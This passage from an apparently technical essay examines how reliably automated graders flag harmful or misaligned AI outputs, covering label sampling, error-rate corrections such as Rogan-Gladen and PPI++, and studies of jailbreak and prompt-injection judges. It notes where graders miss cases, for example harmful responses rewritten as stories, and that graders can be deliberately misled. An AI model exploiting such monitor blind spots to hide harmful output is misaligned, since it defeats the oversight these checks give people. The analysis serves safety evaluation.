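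These results don't isolate the effect of preference training, because the tuning also taught the models to follow instructions, and their developers have not published all their methods and data. Testing the preference explanation would require comparing the same model just before and just after preference training. Also, scores that pile up at 8 out of 9 show leniency and restriction of range rather than central tendency.

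A simpler possibility is that models favour certain digits. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measured how much models favoured each number and corrected their scores for this preference. On one task, most graders gave a 3 to most samples, although 4 was the top score and the most common human score. The models had little general preference for 3, so the correction made a 3 even more likely and left accuracy almost unchanged.

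## Checking flags against human labels

Many safety tests publish only the share of outputs that a grader flags. To check this figure, people label a sample of the outputs as true cases or non-cases without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the tester counts the false flags and misses. Choosing the sample is the hardest part. When a behaviour is rare, a random sample contains too few true cases to estimate sensitivity, so it makes sense to label a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the unflagged ones. But people must still label many unflagged outputs, because all the misses are among them, and the tester must then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

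Suppose a grader flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and people label a random sample of 200 flagged outputs and a random sample of 400 unflagged ones.

| | Outputs in the test | Labelled | True cases among those labelled | Estimated true cases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 500 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 300 |
| **Not flagged** | 9,500 | 400 | 4 (1%) | 95 |

The grader caught about 300 of 395 true cases, a sensitivity of 76 percent. It wrongly flagged about 200 of 9,605 non-cases, so its specificity is 98 percent. Calculating directly from the 600 labels would give a sensitivity of 97 percent and a specificity of 83 percent, because people labelled 40 percent of the flagged outputs but only 4 percent of the rest.

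Even the weighted sensitivity is uncertain, because it depends on only four labels. The 95 percent confidence interval for 4 in 400 runs from about 0.3 to 2.5 percent. At the low end, 26 cases would have been missed and the sensitivity would be 92 percent. At the high end, 241 would have been missed and the sensitivity would be 55 percent. Labelling more unflagged outputs would narrow this range, but labelling the remaining 300 flagged ones would barely change it.

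Testers can find misses with less labelling by concentrating on suspicious unflagged outputs, such as those that a second grader flags, as long as they record each group's size and weight it accordingly. Two audits looked for hard cases but did not weight them. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses, including extra cases on which automated graders disagreed. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* reports its author's hand check of 100 responses, many of them disputed or close to the cut-off. Both papers warn that the proportions in these samples do not estimate the rates in the full set, so the audits can show what kinds of mistakes graders make but not how often.

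### What common shortcuts hide

Percent agreement with human labels doesn't show whether a grader flags too often or too rarely. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests whether web-browsing agents resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The sampling was good. People labelled a random half of the main test, 1,584 runs, without knowing which system had produced each one. But the paper reports only percent agreement, which was 90.66 percent for attack success. That leaves about 148 disagreements, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 9 points below the reported one, if all were false flags, to 9 points above, if all were misses. High agreement is also easy to reach when a behaviour is rare. If the true rate is 2 percent, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 98 percent of the time.

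A sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses can mislead unless the results are weighted by how common each group is in the full data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ways of training models to refuse harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Two people labelled 100 responses that the grader had flagged and 100 that it had not, and found 1 false flag and 13 misses. The paper concludes that it slightly underestimates rates of harm, and that the benefit of its own training method is, if anything, larger than reported.

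These counts support neither conclusion. If 13 percent of unflagged responses were harmful in a test with a flagged rate of 10 percent, the true rate would be 21.6 percent, more than double. A model that nearly always refuses presumably has fewer hidden cases than that, but the pooled sample cannot show how many fewer. The claim about the training method assumes that the grader misses the same share of the harmful responses from every model. If harmful responses instead made up the same 13 percent of every model's unflagged responses, the true rate would be

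true rate = 0.13 + 0.86 × flagged rate

and the real benefit would be 14 percent smaller than the reported one. Only separate results for each training method could settle this, and 13 misses are too few to divide up.

Some published error rates use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6 percent and a false positive rate of 3.7 percent, based on 270 responses labelled by two experts. Both rates divide by all 270 responses, with 26 misses and 10 false flags as the numerators. The reported precision of 94.4 percent implies about 169 correct flags, and therefore about 195 true cases and 75 non-cases. The grader thus missed 13 percent of the true cases and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the non-cases, although the paper describes it as rarely too strict.

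The paper also calls its attack success rates conservative lower bounds. If the grader misses 13 percent of successful attacks and wrongly flags 13 percent of failed ones, its rates are lower bounds only when more than half the attacks succeed. If 20 percent succeeded, the grader would flag 28 percent.

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) avoided the sampling problem by labelling every answer. They put 1,124 questions about human rights to four chatbots, and two annotators compared the 4,496 answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Four inexpensive models then graded the answers. The main results leave out answers that the annotators called partially aligned. Given the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 62 percent of 711 such answers, Grok 47 percent and the Qatari model Fanar 9 percent. A real test includes borderline answers, so a check that drops them leaves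 out a large source of disagreement between graders.

Fanar's recall also depends on how refusals are counted. With the shorter of the two basic prompts, its safety filter let it judge 78 percent of the aligned answers but only 37 percent of the misaligned ones. The published recall of 32 percent covers only the answers it judged. If refusals count as failures to flag, recall falls to 12 percent.

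Human labels are expensive, so a tester may use a stronger model's verdicts instead. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) does this for Garak, an open-source tool that sends attacks to a model and counts the successes. Most of Garak's built-in detectors apply fixed rules, such as matching keywords. A Grok-4.1 grader judged the same responses and disagreed with the detectors on more than 5 percent of them in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories. This is mainly evidence that keyword rules and language models give different verdicts, and it cannot show which of them is right.

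Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the reference for judging the other graders. Across the 22 categories, Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 on 89 percent of responses, and Garak's detectors agreed with it on 72 percent. To check GPT-5.2, one author labelled 200 responses and found 10 false flags and 4 misses. Four of the false flags were in the Encoding category. Categories had only about eight labels each on average, so GPT-5.2 may have been wrong on about half of the Encoding responses, and the other graders' measured accuracy there means little. Any errors that Grok shares with GPT-5.2 would also make Grok look more accurate than it is.

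### One set of responses, four flagged rates

HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, comes with 596 model responses, each labelled by three people. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with the majority label. One was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for this purpose. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short prompt to judge whether the response complied with the request.

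Gao reports precision and recall but not the share of responses flagged, which can be calculated. Phi-3.5-mini made 175 correct flags with a recall of 0.648, so there were about 270 true cases. Its precision was 0.810, so it flagged 216 responses, or 36 percent of the total.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Non-cases wrongly flagged | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
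| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 3% |

People found 45 percent of the responses harmful. A paper could have reported an attack success rate of 3 percent or 53 percent for the same responses, depending on which of these graders it used.

Gao concludes that the classifier flags too much while the prompted models miss too much. For Phi, this is true only because nearly half the responses were harmful. Phi wrongly flagged almost as large a share of the harmless responses as the classifier did, which is hard to see from precision because precision rises with the share of responses that are harmful. If that share were 5 percent and the error rates stayed the same, Phi would flag 15 percent of responses and the classifier 20 percent, at least three times the true rate.

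The very low recall of the two Qwen models is probably weak evidence about better graders. Gao compressed all the models to run on one free graphics processor and did not tune the prompts. Gao acknowledges that the prompts' wording may explain some of the misses. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's developers built this set to validate it.

Still, prompted graders differ widely on at least one set of responses besides Gao's. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* concerns models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow bad examples, in this case risky financial advice. Three graders scored the same 400 answers from one such model, and the share counted as misaligned was 9.85 percent with GPT-4o, 5.75 percent with GPT-OSS and 0.5 percent with Llama-3.1-8B.

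### Labels for flagged outputs only

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, ICML 2026) has the largest set of human labels here. The team put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models using five attack methods, one of which just repeats the plain request. A grader called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. The labels run from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counts as harmful.

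The team then tested four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each pairing of model and attack. The graders averaged about 57 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy varied with the attack, the topic and the model that produced the outputs. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 58 percent for the larger Gemma model. Moving the cut-off didn't help much. On Llama's outputs, one grader's scores were little better than chance at ranking harmful responses above harmless ones.

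"Coin flip" describes the graders' accuracy on this sample, which contains only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Plain refusals, which are easy to judge, are mostly missing. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs and 220 of those are harmful. A second grader guesses at random on these 1,000 and correctly clears the other 9,000, which are all harmless. Its specificity is 96 percent across the whole test, even though it does no better than chance on the labelled part. It would still report a success rate of 5 percent when the true rate is 2.2 percent. The paper's warning about inflated success rates can therefore be right even if the graders are far better than chance overall.

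Schwinn and colleagues had people label only outputs that StrongREJECT flagged, so they cannot estimate how many harmful outputs it missed. They can estimate the other four graders' misses only among those flagged outputs. They chose this design to save money, since one attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them fail. The cost justifies labelling few unflagged outputs, but not skipping them entirely. Both they and Gao multiply the reported success rate by precision, which corrects for false flags but not for missed cases.

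The paper also misprints a key figure. It reports 1,437 of the labelled outputs as harmful (78 percent) and 5,205 as harmless (22 percent), but 1,437 of 6,642 is 22 percent. The percentages must be swapped, rather than the counts. The paper says the number of outputs falls with each step from a score of 1 to a score of 5, so the three harmful scores could account for at most 60 percent of the total, not 78 percent.

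Human labellers rejected almost four in five of StrongREJECT's flags. They counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work. This broad definition should have made false flags rarer, so it cannot explain them. The figure depends on the mix of attacks, so it does not give StrongREJECT's usual precision.

Using several graders may not replace human labels, because graders can make the same mistakes. For three of the four graders, accuracy fell from 51–59 percent to 17–30 percent on outputs that all the other graders had misjudged. If their errors were independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. On several requests, the graders were nearly unanimous but usually wrong.

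Schwinn and colleagues suggest keeping only the 41 requests on which graders were most accurate, which raises average accuracy from 57 to 70 percent. Some of that gain is probably luck, since they chose the requests by the same measure. A test limited to these requests would also leave out the harms that are hardest to judge.

### How errors change with the material

Writing style alone can change a grader's error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with them at least 99 percent of the time, so the rewriting had rarely changed whether a response was harmful. When the responses were written as stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36 percent of the harmful ones, up from 12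 percent, and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the harmless ones, down from 22 percent. If 5 percent of a model's outputs were harmful, the classifier would flag 25 percent of all its outputs in the original style but 16 or 17 percent if they were written as stories, so the model would look a third safer when it wrote stories.

WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2 to 12 percent with stories, while Llama Guard missed slightly fewer harmful responses but made more false flags. Bullet points had little effect. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 50 harmful responses, so a change of 24 percentage points in the miss rate is 12 responses.

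Together, this experiment, Gao's, and the comparison by Wan and colleagues described earlier show that a single validation provides little information about the HarmBench classifier.

| Responses graded | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, HarmBench validation set | 97% | 84% |
| Eiras and colleagues, original style | 88% | 78% |
| Eiras and colleagues, stories | 64% | 86% |
| Wan and colleagues, Llama-3 under attack | 38% | 100% |

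The people who labelled these sets may have used different standards, and the last row is based on 26 true cases. But the two middle rows use the same responses in different styles, so different standards can't explain the gap between them.

Even a grader with constant error rates needs a separate check on each chatbot, because the gap between its flag rate and the true violation rate depends on the true rate. The full labels in UDHRBench make it possible to separate this effect from real changes in the error rates. Across all the answers, the Grok grader with the shorter prompt caught 75 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 6 percent of acceptable answers. The last column applies these averages to each chatbot.

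| Chatbot graded | Violations according to people | Flags from Grok | Flags expected from average error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 126 | 158 | 144 |
| Grok | 473 | 384 | 386 |
| Gemini | 404 | 345 | 336 |
| Fanar | 95 | 73 | 94 |

Grok overcounted ChatGPT's violations and undercounted its own. The expected figures show almost the same pattern, so this need not be favouritism. Grok's errors cancel when the true violation rate is 19 percent, and it tends to overcount below that rate and undercount above it. ChatGPT's true rate is 13 percent and Grok's is 48 percent. For Fanar, however, Grok flagged 21 fewer answers than expected. This is more than chance would explain, so Grok's error rates must have been different on Fanar's answers. A correction based on the average rates would make Fanar look better than it is.

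There are often too few conversations to run separate checks as large as the 600-label example. Bloom's launch tests, for instance, had only 300 for each pairing of model and behaviour. A tester could label a smaller sample from every pairing to look for large differences in error rates, and use the remaining labels for the most important comparisons between models. Differences between types of test deserve the same attention as differences between models. In the Garak study, Grok matched the GPT-5.2 reference on 74 percent of responses in one attack category and on all responses in two others.

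Someone who wants a particular verdict can also deliberately mislead a grader, so error rates measured on ordinary outputs may not hold for outputs written to mislead it.

### Do safety graders err in one direction?

The evidence does not show that automated graders are generally too strict or too lenient. GPT-4o-mini made more misses than false flags in the study of training methods (13 against 1), but more false flags than misses on the human rights answers (268 against 115). Changing only the prompt reversed the balance for Gemini on the same answers. It made more false flags than misses with the shortest prompt (224 against 189), but more misses than false flags with a longer prompt that included four examples (206 against 145).

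The balance of errors in a labelled sample is also a poor guide to a test of rare behaviour, where false flags matter far more than misses. Most of the graders here would overcount a behaviour with a true rate of 2 percent if they flagged harmless outputs as often as they did in these studies. They may flag fewer in an ordinary safety test, where harmless outputs should be easier to recognize. Raad and colleagues wrote their questions to provoke violations, and most of the other samples consist of responses to attacks.

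These studies did not test how much easier they are for frontier graders. Most of the graders were small or inexpensive models, or classifiers built on older ones. Among the stronger models, GPT-5.2's errors are known only from 200 responses that one person labelled. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with people on 82 percent of the 200 responses in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, while GPT-4o-mini, a much older and cheaper model, agreed on 93 percent. The paper does not report whether Sonnet 5 flagged too much or too little. Both checks used single responses, so they provide little evidence about grading the long agent transcripts that frontier graders now read.

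For rare behaviour, the most important missing figure is the grader's specificity on ordinary outputs. If people label *n* non-cases and the grader flags none of them, the false-flag rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 harmless transcripts with no false flags. At ten minutes each, reading them takes 500 hours for one model and one type of test.

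## Correcting a flagged rate

A tester who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flagged rate. Solving the flagged-rate formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − (1 − specificity)) / *J*

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The subtraction removes the flags the grader would produce even if no output showed the behaviour, and dividing by *J* undoes the shrinkage of real differences.

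The grader in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, flagged 4.7 percent of outputs (4.74 before rounding) when the true rate was 2 percent. Subtracting 3 leaves 1.74, and dividing by 0.87 returns the true rate of 2 percent. The table shows how the corrected rate changes if the tester's values for the grader's error rates are slightly wrong.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
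|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.3% |

An error of ten points in sensitivity moves the answer by 0.3 points. An error of one point in specificity moves it by 1.1.

The last row is negative because a grader with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5 percent of outputs even when none of them shows the behaviour. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists frequent negative estimates among the method's main faults. A negative estimate can also be a useful warning. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that no true rate could have produced that combination of flagged rate and error rates, so the error rates may come from unsuitable material. For the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark described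 earlier, the error rates from its labelled responses would give a corrected rate of minus 59 percent when no attack is used.

### How many labels a rare behaviour needs

A corrected rate is uncertain for three reasons: the test contains a limited number of outputs, and people have labelled a limited number of cases and of non-cases. Write *f* for the flagged rate among *n* outputs and *t* for the corrected rate. If people labelled *m*₁ cases and *m*₀ non-cases to measure the sensitivity *se* and the specificity *sp*, then

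variance = [ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

and the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. At a true rate of 2 percent, the formula multiplies the uncertainty about specificity by 0.96 and the uncertainty about sensitivity by 0.0004. Labelled non-cases therefore matter far more than labelled cases.

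Even if the test is so large that the first term vanishes, the example grader needs a lot of them:

| Labelled non-cases | Margin of error around a corrected rate of 2% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±3.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.2 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points |

With 1,000 labelled non-cases, the range is 0.8 to 3.2 percent, though fewer labelled non-cases are needed for a better grader. If such a grader wrongly flags 1 of 1,000 non-cases, its false-flag rate is unlikely to be above 0.6 percent.

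Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A validation study had measured the test's specificity on 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4 percent with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the survey is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 10 percent. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity on only 32 people.

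Izbicki and colleagues also object that the Rogan-Gladen estimator treats error rates as known exactly. This is a fault in how people use the estimator, since the 1978 paper included terms for estimated error rates.

The margin also depends on the number of outputs in the test. With 300 conversations, as in Bloom's launch tests, the first term alone gives a margin of 2.8 points for this grader, and more labelling elsewhere would not reduce it.

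Lee and colleagues adapt the interval for small samples. Before calculating it, they add one imaginary correct verdict and one wrong one to the cases, and the same to the non-cases, so that a grader with no observed errors doesn't appear perfect. They also add about two imaginary flagged outputs and two unflagged ones to the test. In simulations with 200 labels, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, these intervals contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except near the point where the grader's errors cancel.

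They also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between non-cases and cases:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*f* − 1) × √[(1 − *sp*) / (1 − *se*)]

The rule gives about 11 non-cases per case for the example grader. With 1,100 labels, that split has a margin of error of 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for an equal split. The rule assumes the grader is accurate, so that the flagged rate is close to the true rate. The example grader's flagged rate is more than double the true rate, and the best split is nearer 28 to 1, but using that split would hardly narrow the interval.

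A random sample at a true rate of 2 percent has 49 non-cases per case, which is almost as good. Calibration sets, the labelled outputs from which testers estimate a grader's errors, often contain roughly equal numbers of cases and non-cases. That balance suits a comparison of graders but uses labels inefficiently when correcting a low rate.

Lee and colleagues also extend the correction to more than two categories, which is relevant to compressed scores. They simulated 1,000 conference papers rated from "strong reject" to "strong accept" by a grader biased toward the middle categories. The grader put 312 papers in "weak accept" when 250 belonged there, and 127 in "reject" instead of 150. The correction brought these counts to 265 and 150. However, it also increased their random error, and it requires enough labels in every category. On a 10-point safety scale, the highest scores would usually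 have too few labels.

### When the grader adds nothing

A tester with 1,000 human labels could also ignore the grader. If people label 1,000 outputs chosen at random from the test and 2 percent are true cases, the margin of error is 0.9 points. Using the same labels to estimate the grader's error rates and then correct its verdicts gives a wider margin of 1.2 points, even with an unlimited number of graded outputs.

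Lee and colleagues calculate that if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 50 percent, both must be at least 85 percent for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. By the same formula, both must be at least 98 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. At that rate, a grader with 90 percent sensitivity would need a specificity of about 98.6 percent.

None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tried was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Both benchmarks concern preferences between answers, and people often disagree about those, so graders may do better on safety policies with sharper definitions.

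### Multiplying by precision

A common shortcut is to multiply the flagged rate by the grader's precision, as Gao and the team behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* did with the data described earlier. The product is the share of outputs that are both flagged and true cases, so

flagged rate × precision = true rate × sensitivity

Multiplying the example grader's flagged rate of 4.74 percent by its precision of 0.38 gives 1.8 percent, which is close to the true rate because the grader misses only a tenth of the cases. Gao's Qwen2.5-7B missed more than four fifths of cases, so the same calculation gives 8 percent when the true rate was 45 percent.

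The shortcut gets worse when a tester carries the precision over to another model. Precision depends on the true rate, as the formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* makes explicit:

precision = *se* × true rate / [*se* × true rate + (1 − *sp*) × (1 − true rate)]

The table applies the precision of 0.38, measured at a true rate of 2 percent, to two other models.

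| True rate | Flagged rate | Actual precision | Flagged rate × 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 38% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 77% | 4.4% |

The worst model misbehaves 20 times as often as the best, but the adjusted figures differ by a factor of only 3.4.

Within a single test, the shortcut is easy to correct by adding the missed cases. In the 600-label example, this gave an estimate of 395 true cases in 10,000 outputs. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives exactly the same estimate with that example's error rates, because those rates come from the same counts. The formula is useful only when the error rates come from elsewhere.

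### Combining human labels with the grader's flags

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method for a test in which people have labelled a random sample of the outputs. It measures how much the grader overcounts in the sample and subtracts that from the flagged rate of the whole test:

estimate = flagged rate in the test − (flagged rate in the sample − true rate in the sample)

Suppose the example grader flags 4.74 percent of a large test. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, it flags 51, while people find 25 true cases in the same sample. The grader therefore overcounts by 2.6 percentage points, and subtracting this from 4.74 percent gives an estimated true rate of 2.1 percent.

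A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and lets the tester decide how far to trust the grader:

estimate = true rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the test − flagged rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone. In a very large test, the best λ is the share of true cases among flagged outputs minus the share among unflagged ones, which is about 0.38 here. The sample contained a slightly higher share of flagged outputs than the full test, so it probably contained slightly too many true cases. PPI++ therefore lowers the human estimate from 2.5 percent to 2.4 percent.

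Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the methods mathematically. With a large random sample from the same test, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can achieve. Ordinary prediction-powered inference comes next, and Rogan-Gladen is last. Their formulas give these margins for the running example, with 1,000 random labels and a very large test:

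| Method | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.87 points | ±0.87 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.24 | ±0.36 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.09 | ±0.34 |
| PPI++ | ±0.71 | ±0.34 |

With the less specific grader, only PPI++ estimates the rate better than human labels alone. With the more specific grader, the choice of method hardly matters, and adding the grader's flags improves the estimate as much as collecting several times as many human labels.

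In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. The true rates ranged from 10 to 90 percent, so the simulations did not cover rare behaviour. The labels were always a random sample of the test data, which is the best case for prediction-powered inference.

They then tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 votes in each comparison. The 90 percent intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give a narrower interval of 23 to 26 points, so the graders, whose *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46, apparently did not make the estimates more precise.

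Another way to work with few labels is to restrict the error rates to a plausible range. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use maximum likelihood estimation to choose the true rate, sensitivity and false-flag rate that together make the observed counts most likely. They allow each error rate to vary only within a 75 percent credible interval calculated from the labelled outputs. This excludes implausible error rates but introduces some bias if the real ones lie outside the interval.

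The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about as much as 10 percent more labels would. Grouping outputs by the grader's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30 percent, equivalent to about 40 percent more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

When the behaviour is rare, the range for the false-flag rate needs the most care. Shen and colleagues show that when each error rate is fixed at a single value, a small error in the false-flag rate biases the corrected rate (1 − true rate) / true rate times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. At a true rate of 2 percent, that is 49 times as much. Their theory doesn't cover the ranges they use in practice, so the evidence for the full method comes from their experiments.

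### One calibration set for many models

The Rogan-Gladen estimator is attractive despite its wide intervals because sensitivity and specificity are properties of the grader. A tester could measure them once and correct the results of every later model without paying for new labels.

Lee and colleagues defend this idea on the explicit assumption that the grader flags the same share of true cases, and the same share of non-cases, in the calibration set and the test. The true rate may differ between the two. Other methods require further assumptions. Suppose the tester calibrates the example grader at a true rate of 2 percent, and the rate then rises to 10 percent. The grader now flags 11.7 percent of outputs. Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 10 percent, while prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 9.0 percent. Using the old shares of true cases among flagged and unflagged outputs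 gives 4.6 percent.

The assumption is reasonable when a tester repeats a test on the same model and only the frequency of the behaviour has changed. It is harder to defend for a different model, which may write at a different length or refuse in a different style. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could make the assumption false.

Fiedler calculated what happens then. If a tester corrects model A's result with error rates measured on model B, the bias is

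bias = [true rate × (*se*A − *se*B) − (1 − true rate) × (*sp*A − *sp*B)] / *J*B

For a rare behaviour, the second term dominates, so even a small difference in specificity between the models matters.

Comparing two models with a shared correction has a further weakness. The false flags cancel, and what remains is

corrected difference = difference in flagged rates / *J*

If a grader is better than chance, applying the same correction to two flagged rates doesn't change which one is higher. The correction therefore can't repair a wrong ranking, and it makes the gap look larger.

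Fiedler first tested this in simulations with two models whose true rates differed by 5 points. In one set, the grader's *J* was 0.05 higher on one model than on the other. Even at moderate values of *J*, the 95 percent intervals from the shared correction missed the true difference too often, and they missed it more often as *J* fell. In another set, *J* was 0.3 on the first model and equal or higher on the second. The shared correction's bias grew with the gap in *J*. At a gap of 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than no correction, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Intervals from PPI++ with separate labels for each model contained the true difference close to 95 percent of the time throughout both sets.

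The tests on real data include the biology comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 described earlier and three other subjects from the same multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether a model's reasoning led to the correct answer without seeing the answer letter. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen, as if Gemma were a new model with no labelling budget. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models.

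The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and grader | True | Uncorrected | Shared correction | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
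| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

The shared correction moved the result further from the truth in all eight rows. In biology, its intervals also fell entirely on the wrong side of zero. With Mistral Large as the grader, the interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, although Gemma was actually ahead.

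Measuring each model's error rates separately avoided the confident mistake, but the result was too uncertain to be useful. Even with twice as many labels, the Rogan-Gladen interval for the same comparison ran from −63.5 to +52.8. The interval is this wide because dividing by Mistral Large's *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers magnifies chance fluctuations.

PPI++ was closer to the truth than the uncorrected difference in six rows. In the other two, the uncorrected difference was accurate only because the errors on the two models happened to cancel. In biology, PPI++ gave the right direction but made Gemma's lead about three times too large. The two graders' estimates were very similar, and PPI++ relies mostly on the reference labels when *J* is as low as it was on Gemma. So the third of the questions used for calibration probably favoured Gemma, by chance, more than the rest did.

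Giving PPI++ a shared calibration set would not help. Fiedler proves that the estimate would remain unbiased only if λ equaled 1/*J*, which turns the formula into Rogan-Gladen.

The estimator from Lee and colleagues still works when its assumption holds. These results also come from weak graders and common outcomes, with true accuracies between 31 and 77 percent. But safety graders can have different error rates on different models too, as the Grok grader did on Fanar's answers to the human rights questions.

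Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference. This can reveal a bad shared correction, but it doesn't rule out every bad one. In maths, the interval included zero for both graders, and the shared correction still gave wrong answers with high confidence.

For rare behaviour, a proper check for a change in specificity would take more labelling than it saves. A tester needs about 5,300 labelled non-cases from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 0.97 to 0.96. With that many labels, the tester could estimate each model's rate directly.

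### When the material changes

A single set of error rates can also fail when the test contains a different mix of material from the calibration set. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless short chats and 6 percent of harmless long agent transcripts. The calibration set is 80 percent chats, so its average false-flag rate is 2 percent. The new test is 80 percent agent transcripts, so its average is 5 percent. If the true rate in the new test is 2 percent and the sensitivity is 0.90, the grader flags 6.7 percent of the test, and the Rogan-Gladen correction, using the calibration set's false-flag rate, gives 5.3 percent.

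Correcting the flagged rate separately for chats and agent transcripts, then weighting the two corrected rates by each type's share of the new test, gives the right answer. Lee and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their method. It becomes impractical when length, language, topic and style all matter, because the labels have to cover every combination.

*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) proposes multicalibration as a solution. Ordinary calibration adjusts a grader's scores so that about 30 percent of the outputs with a score of 0.3 are true cases. Multicalibration also requires this to hold within many groups that may overlap, such as long outputs and outputs in French. The tester then averages the adjusted scores over the new test.

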